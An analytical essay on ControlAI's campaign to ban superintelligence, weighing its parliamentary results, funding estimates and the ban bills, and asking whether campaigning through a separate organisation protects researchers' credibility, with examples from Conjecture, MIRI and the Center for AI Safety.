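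One forum commenter was unimpressed, pointing out that the Lords has little power and debates five to ten issues every working day. He considered signatures and briefings weak evidence of influence, and said he would find it more convincing if many lawmakers made an AI takeover one of their main issues. Alfour answered that policy experts had told ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and superintelligence, and that the signatures proved them wrong. The head of CeSIA, a French organisation that also raises awareness of AI risk, agreed that the results were impressive.

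Alfour is right that many politicians will, after a single meeting, sign a statement that mentions extinction. But he used this success to argue that people who work on model testing, or in government AI institutes, had chosen badly. To show that, he would have to compare what their work achieves with what campaigning achieves, and he can't do that by counting signatures.

### A comparison with eight other campaigns

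To judge whether 125 signatures was a good result, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. They disclosed all of this and invited criticism. They concluded that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate in the comparison, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign.

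Several of the eight campaigns are hard to compare with ControlAI. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors, and Results UK spent 40 years bringing parliamentarians into cross-party groups. Three others did collect MPs' signatures on a specific demand. The table below uses the comparison's figures but counts only MPs, assuming half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters sit in the Commons.

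| Campaign | Demand | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | binding regulation of powerful AI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | a referendum on the European Union | 87 | 12 months | about 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | a binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

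On this measure ControlAI is level with Zero Hour and well behind the other two. It looks faster in the original comparison because that count includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The claim about resources is also doubtful, since Zero Hour had only one or two people working on parliament.

But ControlAI started from a much harder position. Polls showed 61% public support for a referendum before the People's Pledge began, and Friends of the Earth had more than 100 staff and a coalition of over 100 organisations. MPs who backed the Big Ask mostly signed a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts, and few lawmakers had heard of its issue. It arguably did well for a small new group, but it has not matched the Big Ask, which achieved the Climate Change Act of 2008.

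ControlAI also had far less access to ministers than the AI industry did. Government records show that ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI with industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all groups from outside industry had 28 combined. The gap is partly because ControlAI chose to concentrate on MPs and peers without government posts. But ministers control most of parliament's time and decide which bills the government supports, so campaigners who want a law eventually have to persuade them.

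### Ten percent for $50 million

In April 2026 Miotti and colleagues asked large donors to help scale the method up. They estimated that ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of securing an international ban on superintelligence with $50 million a year, and about a 30% chance with $500 million.

The smaller budget would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress and for work on the British scale in every other G7 country. About $16 million would go to advertising. Miotti and colleagues expect a campaign for a ban to face far less opposition than most political campaigns, because almost nobody wants to die, whatever their party or income. By contrast, they note that a Californian ballot measure on the employment status of app drivers cost its campaigners roughly $220 million because two sides were fighting over it.

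According to a footnote, they produced the probabilities "mostly by gut feeling". In the discussion that followed, one of them said that two of the three had guessed separately and both got about 10% and 30%. He had first listed the main barriers and estimated ControlAI's chance of passing each one if it had passed those before it. But he worried that anyone could make the product of these estimates as low as they liked by adding more barriers, so he went back to his intuition.

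The footnote lists six barriers:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while it grows very fast.
- Its estimates of what money can buy, such as advertising views per dollar, hold up.
- The method works at this scale, and donors keep paying if a ban takes longer than a year.
- The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries.
- Governments act on an accurate understanding of the risk.
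- The United States and China join the ban, or the countries behind it are strong enough to deter those that do not.

The overall chance is the product of the six conditional probabilities, so they have to average about 68% for it to reach 10% (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10). If each were 50%, the overall chance would be about 1.6%. Many readers would give the last barrier alone much less than 50%. Two people who work together and reach the same figure provide little independent confirmation.

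Critics on the forum made a similar complaint. One objected to putting the 10% chance in the original title and asked for evidence that ControlAI's earlier forecasts had been accurate. Another asked why the larger figure was 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%. Defenders answered that people on the forum routinely state probabilities based on gut feeling. ControlAI changed the title, but the author maintained that any model of something as chaotic as public opinion would come down to guesses. That is true, and a good reason for donors to give the number little weight. They can judge the plan better by ControlAI's record, which includes hundreds of briefings but no law.

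A more serious objection was that the plan could backfire. One commenter argued that warnings about AI had led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, because some people who heard that AI was dangerous decided to build it themselves. Politicians want power, he wrote, so convincing them that AI could be a superweapon would start a race to build it. A ControlAI author replied that the founders of those companies had acted as entrepreneurs and researchers usually do, whereas democratic governments spread decisions over many people, which should favour caution. He also argued that superintelligence would not empower anyone, because its makers would lose control of it.

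This reply depends on politicians accepting both that superintelligence will be powerful and that it will be uncontrollable. A leader who believes only the first has every reason to want it before anyone else. Donald Trump sounded much like this in September 2026, when he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Nothing suggests that he got the idea from ControlAI, but his remark shows that awareness of superintelligence alone does not make a leader cautious. This supports ControlAI's insistence on talking specifically about extinction.

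The ControlAI author also argued that ControlAI had to spread awareness whatever the side effects, because he thought everyone would die without a global ban and no ban was possible without mass awareness. But by ControlAI's own estimate, the $50 million plan had a 90% chance of failing to produce a ban. The world would then have more awareness and no ban, so the side effects matter a good deal. People who think humanity might survive without a ban have even more reason to worry about them. Another commenter thought the remaining danger was limited, because many powerful people already knew about advanced AI.

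### The bills to ban superintelligence

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* states that the group drafted the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. According to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would ban the development of AI that could seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading human authorities. It would also restrict the technologies that lead to such systems, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

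The government refused to support the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government said a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Without government support, a bill from an ordinary MP very rarely becomes law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. ControlAI published their letter, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). These signatures are stronger evidence of support for a ban than the 125 on the campaign statement, because the letter explicitly asks for one.

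In the United States, ControlAI publicly supported a bipartisan House bill that would let regulators limit or shut down dangerous AI systems. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, lists it among several supporters. Lieu was already aware of the danger. According to lgonza, he was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI began its British campaign.

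The bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

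There is no comparable evidence that ControlAI helped write this bill. Roll Call's report does not mention the group. Like the British bill, this one would restrict the precursors of superintelligence and seek an international ban, but other campaigners had called for similar measures. ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in other countries on bans, and by spring 2026 it had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. It may have influenced some of the people involved, but the briefings do not show that it wrote or prompted the bill.

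## Does campaigning cost researchers credibility, and does a separate organisation help?

Researchers who campaign can lose the trust of their peers, of funders, or of lawmakers and the public, and these audiences care about different things. Conjecture had a poor reputation with many safety researchers and some funders, mostly because of what they said its leaders had done in private before ControlAI existed. Experiments suggest that scientists lose little public credibility by supporting most policies, while a scientific journal can lose a lot by endorsing a political candidate. A separate organisation makes lobbying legally easier, but helps credibility much less when the same people lead both organisations.

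### Funders and fellow researchers

The anonymous critics who rated Conjecture's research poorly in June 2023 also questioned its honesty. They worried that Leahy told each audience the story it would find most compelling. One experienced safety researcher recalled Leahy saying he would tell investors the company was very interested in making products, although its main focus was safety. The critics had also heard that Conjecture exaggerated its standing in the field when it met government officials, and that its outreach was losing goodwill among policymakers. They thought the outreach might be alarmist enough to make extinction risk seem less credible, and might prevent others from building relationships with officials.

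Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the sources asked for confidentiality. The critics admitted that this made it hard for Conjecture to respond, and Conjecture complained of the same thing. It also argued that a disagreement about strategy was "bleeding into reputational accusations". Conjecture had criticised people in effective altruism for funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and suspected that this was why they accused it of acting unilaterally. The critics denied this.

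The commenter who defended Conjecture's research had asked current and former staff about the investors, and his impression was that Leahy had told the investors very directly that he wanted to reduce extinction risk. The critics answered that their own sources had spoken either to investors or to Conjecture leaders involved in the negotiations. Both accounts could be true, since Leahy may have been more open with some investors than with others. Conjecture planned both to sell products and to work on alignment, so it could honestly stress either one. It would have misled people only if they came away with the wrong idea of which had priority.

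Habryka made similar complaints under his own name, in a dialogue with OliviaJ in November 2023. Leahy had once asked the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker for which Habryka evaluated applications, to support EleutherAI. The fund declined because EleutherAI seemed mostly to be making AI more capable, but said it might fund alignment research by some of the same people. Open Philanthropy had never evaluated the application, but according to Habryka, Leahy then told people that it had refused because it was not interested in early-stage alignment research.

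Habryka also said that Alfour had tried hard to get LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, arguing that public criticism made diplomacy with the company harder. This is hard to reconcile with the post on lying and cowardice that Alfour co-wrote later that year. OliviaJ, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year, had heard a somewhat different version, but she too thought that Conjecture often left out information knowing that this would mislead people. She added that its leaders had given her plenty of opportunity to raise her concerns.

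None of this shows that Conjecture lost its peers' trust because of campaigning. Habryka described these incidents in an email in April 2023, and ControlAI launched that October. Leahy was already talking to officials and journalists by April, so his outreach may have contributed, but the most specific complaints are about private dealings. Campaigning does not explain the trouble with funders either. The critics said they would not have recommended funding Conjecture even without their concerns about trust, because it had achieved too little with the money it had already raised.

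Research quality matters more to peers than to other audiences. *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, points out that only other scientists can judge whether a colleague's work is objective. A scientist who campaigns may therefore lose colleagues' trust while keeping the public's. Colleagues who already admire someone's research can overlook the politics, but Conjecture had little research of that kind.

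### The risk of keeping quiet

Habryka and OliviaJ also worried about the opposite problem, that people who work on AI policy lose trust by hiding what they believe. A few people had told OliviaJ they would play down their friendship with her if asked how they knew each other, and wanted her to do the same. Habryka had often heard of people in Washington recruiting others from effective altruism into important policy jobs and asking them to keep quiet about their connections.

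Habryka feared officials would eventually notice that a close-knit group with a shared ideology had gained a lot of power, and would try to drive out everyone connected with it. People caught hiding their affiliations find it very hard to convince anyone that they have stopped. He thought the public had an especially good reason to ask about these connections after the collapse of FTX, the fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been a major donor to effective altruism.

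OliviaJ was more concerned about tone. People who work on AI policy often talk about balancing innovation and safety, and she did not consider this lying. But it doesn't make them sound as if they think everyone might die, so officials may reasonably conclude that the problem is not urgent.

She also understood why people did it. She had heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after they brought up extinction, and other staffers had told her the subject would be received badly. Explaining how AI might take over takes a long time. She was often tempted to mention it briefly and move on to terrorists or cyberattacks, which also worried her and were easier to connect to the policies she was recommending.

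The signatures ControlAI later collected suggest these fears were exaggerated, at least in Britain. But nobody has published what the lawmakers who declined to sign thought of ControlAI afterwards.

### Experiments on public trust

Most of the experimental evidence comes from climate science. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him, as one of the researchers explained in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. The posts represented six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Wilson could discuss policy options, urge people to act or recommend one specific measure without becoming less credible. People trusted him less only when he took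 a position on building new nuclear power plants, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*.

Some of the same researchers then tested whether controversy was the cause. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) had 2,453 Americans read a newspaper article by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version gave only information, and the others added either an uncontroversial or a controversial proposal. For flu, the uncontroversial proposal was a law requiring signs about hand washing, and the controversial one was a law requiring every American to get a flu shot each year.

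The proposal for compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. But the controversial proposal on severe weather raised it by 0.26 points, and the one on climate change made practically no difference, so controversy alone does not predict the damage. Part of the effect depended on what readers thought of Wilson's motives, especially whether they believed he wanted to serve the public.

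Protest is more confrontational than writing a newspaper article, and the evidence on it is mixed. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave 2,856 Americans a story about a climate protest, which was either a legal march or civil disobedience. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, in others the scientist took part, and in the rest only ordinary citizens appeared. Participants found the scientist no less credible for taking part than for endorsing the protest. Every scientist in the stories did one or the other, so the experiment could not show whether endorsement itself reduced credibility. The scientist's involvement did not increase support for the protesters' cause.

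In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) had each participant read two profiles, one of an activist scientist and one of a non-activist. In their first study, with 491 Americans, the activist went to rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave public lectures and talked to the media. Participants thought the activist less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. The difference was small, at about 0.15 standard deviations. A second study, with 636 people, compared a scientist who engaged in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. It found the same kinds of damage, and participants also trusted the activist's field less. Reading the two profiles one after the other may have made the contrast unusually obvious.

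The largest losses of credibility came from the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In summer 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), told a random half of them about the endorsement, and told the rest about the journal's new visual design. The table gives the effect of learning about the endorsement, in standard deviations.

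| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

All four losses among Trump supporters were statistically significant, but only the first of the gains among Biden supporters was. The loss of trust also affected what people did. When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, 37% of the Trump supporters in the control group asked for one from *Nature*, compared with only about 23% of those who had learned of the endorsement. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

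These findings apply only partly to ControlAI. A ban on superintelligence is more like compulsory flu shots than signs about hand washing, so advocating one could well reduce trust somewhat. But ControlAI has worked with lawmakers from several parties, and asking them to support a policy is quite different from endorsing a candidate. The risk would grow if voters came to see a ban as one party's cause. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates.

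The participants were also ordinary Americans who judged a stranger or a journal once, while lawmakers meet campaigners in person and funders may deal with them for years. None of these experiments tested whether a scientist loses less trust by campaigning through a separate organisation. In the first study by Thürmer and colleagues, the activist even told readers there was no strong divide between the research and the activism.

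Zhang's results do suggest two ways a separate organisation might help. First, Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. People expect a campaigning group to campaign, so they may hold it against ControlAI less than they would against a laboratory they had thought neutral. Second, distrust spread from *Nature* to scientists in general, but the effect on scientists was only about 15 to 25% as large. A separate organisation might therefore protect a laboratory from much of the damage, as long as people see the two as different.

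### What a separate organisation changes

American law gives charities a good reason to set up a separate organisation for campaigning. A research charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates, and it can lose its tax status if it breaks these rules. A 501(c)(4) organisation, such as ControlAI's American arm, has no such limit on lobbying. Conjecture is a company, so it did not need ControlAI for this reason. But ControlAI could take money from donors who wanted to fund a campaign and did not expect a return, which a company with investors could hardly do.

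The lobbying organisation's freedom comes at a price for donors. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an American who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a research charity. The donor gets no tax relief on the first $25,000 and deducts the rest at 35%, so the gift really costs

$1,000,000 − 0.35 × $975,000 = $658,750.

Without the deduction, a lobbying organisation receives only about two-thirds as much for the same after-tax cost to the donor. Most private foundations cannot give it significant sums either. The post concludes that lobbying is badly underfunded and that individual donors should step in. A commenter replied that charities doing advocacy are short of money too, because most big funders avoid advocacy whatever its legal form. If he is right, a separate organisation will not persuade those funders to support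 the campaign, though it can assure them that their research grants pay only for research.

Campaigning and research also need different people, because briefing lawmakers takes different skills from running experiments on neural networks. In 2023 the critics advised Conjecture to consider concentrating on one area, such as technical research, and keeping its product and governance teams small. Moving the campaign to a separate organisation is one way to follow that advice.

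Separation helps credibility most when the research goes against the campaign. If a laboratory found good evidence that a new method would align much stronger systems, campaigners who claim that nobody will solve alignment in time would have a strong reason to play it down. Researchers with their own director and funders could publish it anyway, so readers would have more reason to believe them when their results supported the campaign.

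This independence disappears if the same people run both organisations. Leahy and Alfour were still leading Conjecture when they wrote *The Compendium* with Miotti. Whatever the legal arrangements, it seems unlikely that Conjecture would have published a case against ControlAI's main demand.

A separate organisation can reduce trust if it makes the people or money behind a campaign harder to see. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that wants AI companies to be more transparent. The group had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. ControlAI's American donors can stay anonymous in the same way, which invites the suspicion that Habryka warned about.

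A second organisation also doesn't give its leaders more time. Leahy was running a company, advising ControlAI and giving interviews and testimony. He has not published how he divided his time, so outsiders cannot tell how much Conjecture's research suffered. A more serious problem arises if leaders come to believe that research will not succeed in time, because they then have little reason to keep a laboratory going except to support the campaign.

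### Two other arrangements

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on alignment for many years before Conjecture existed, did not set up a separate body. MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that its top priority was now "broad public communication and policy change". It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development. It continued some technical research as a lower priority.

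MIRI expected to lose some credibility by being blunt. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic and not to waste credibility on sounding strange. MIRI rejected the advice because many other organisations were already being diplomatic, and because it thought a softer message would not produce strong enough laws. It accepted that it might be "discounted or uninvited in the short term", but expected to keep its reputation for being straightforward. It also wanted to keep talking to technical audiences, since only they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

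MIRI still attracted donors. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI's first fundraiser since 2019 brought in about $3.4 million, including matched donations. This was well short of the $6 million target but was MIRI's best fundraising result ever. Together with the major donations that followed, it roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. A blunt campaign can evidently find supporters, though these may not be the people who would have paid for alignment research.

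Much of MIRI's research now serves the campaign. For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned both to work out how to halt the development of superintelligence and to talk to policymakers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by members of MIRI's governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), contains a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

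Scher and colleagues are open about the drawbacks, such as lost benefits from AI and the end of America's technological lead. But they start from the view that developers are not on track to solve alignment, and say they will not fully defend it. Their work is useful to someone who already wants a halt and needs to know how to enforce one. Someone who doubts that a halt is necessary will probably want to hear from researchers whose employer is not campaigning for it.

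The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, separated its research from its campaigning. It is a 501(c)(3) charity, and its Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) (Center for AI Safety, 2025). The fund started small, with two employees and revenue of $718,870 in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. By 2025 it was spending $310,000 a year on lobbying.

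The CAIS Action Fund also presents its work differently. It describes its purpose as maintaining American leadership in AI and protecting against threats to national security. Its priorities include chip manufacturing and preventing malicious use, and it does not mention extinction when describing itself. This may well persuade lawmakers who would dismiss MIRI to listen, but OliviaJ thought this kind of language failed to convey how worried people were. The separation would not protect the Center much if the fund caused a scandal, because the two share a name and work closely together in Washington.

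Conjecture and ControlAI shared some of the same people. The overlap hardly matters to a British MP who has never heard of Conjecture, but researchers who already distrusted Leahy in 2023 had no reason to trust him more when he spoke for ControlAI.
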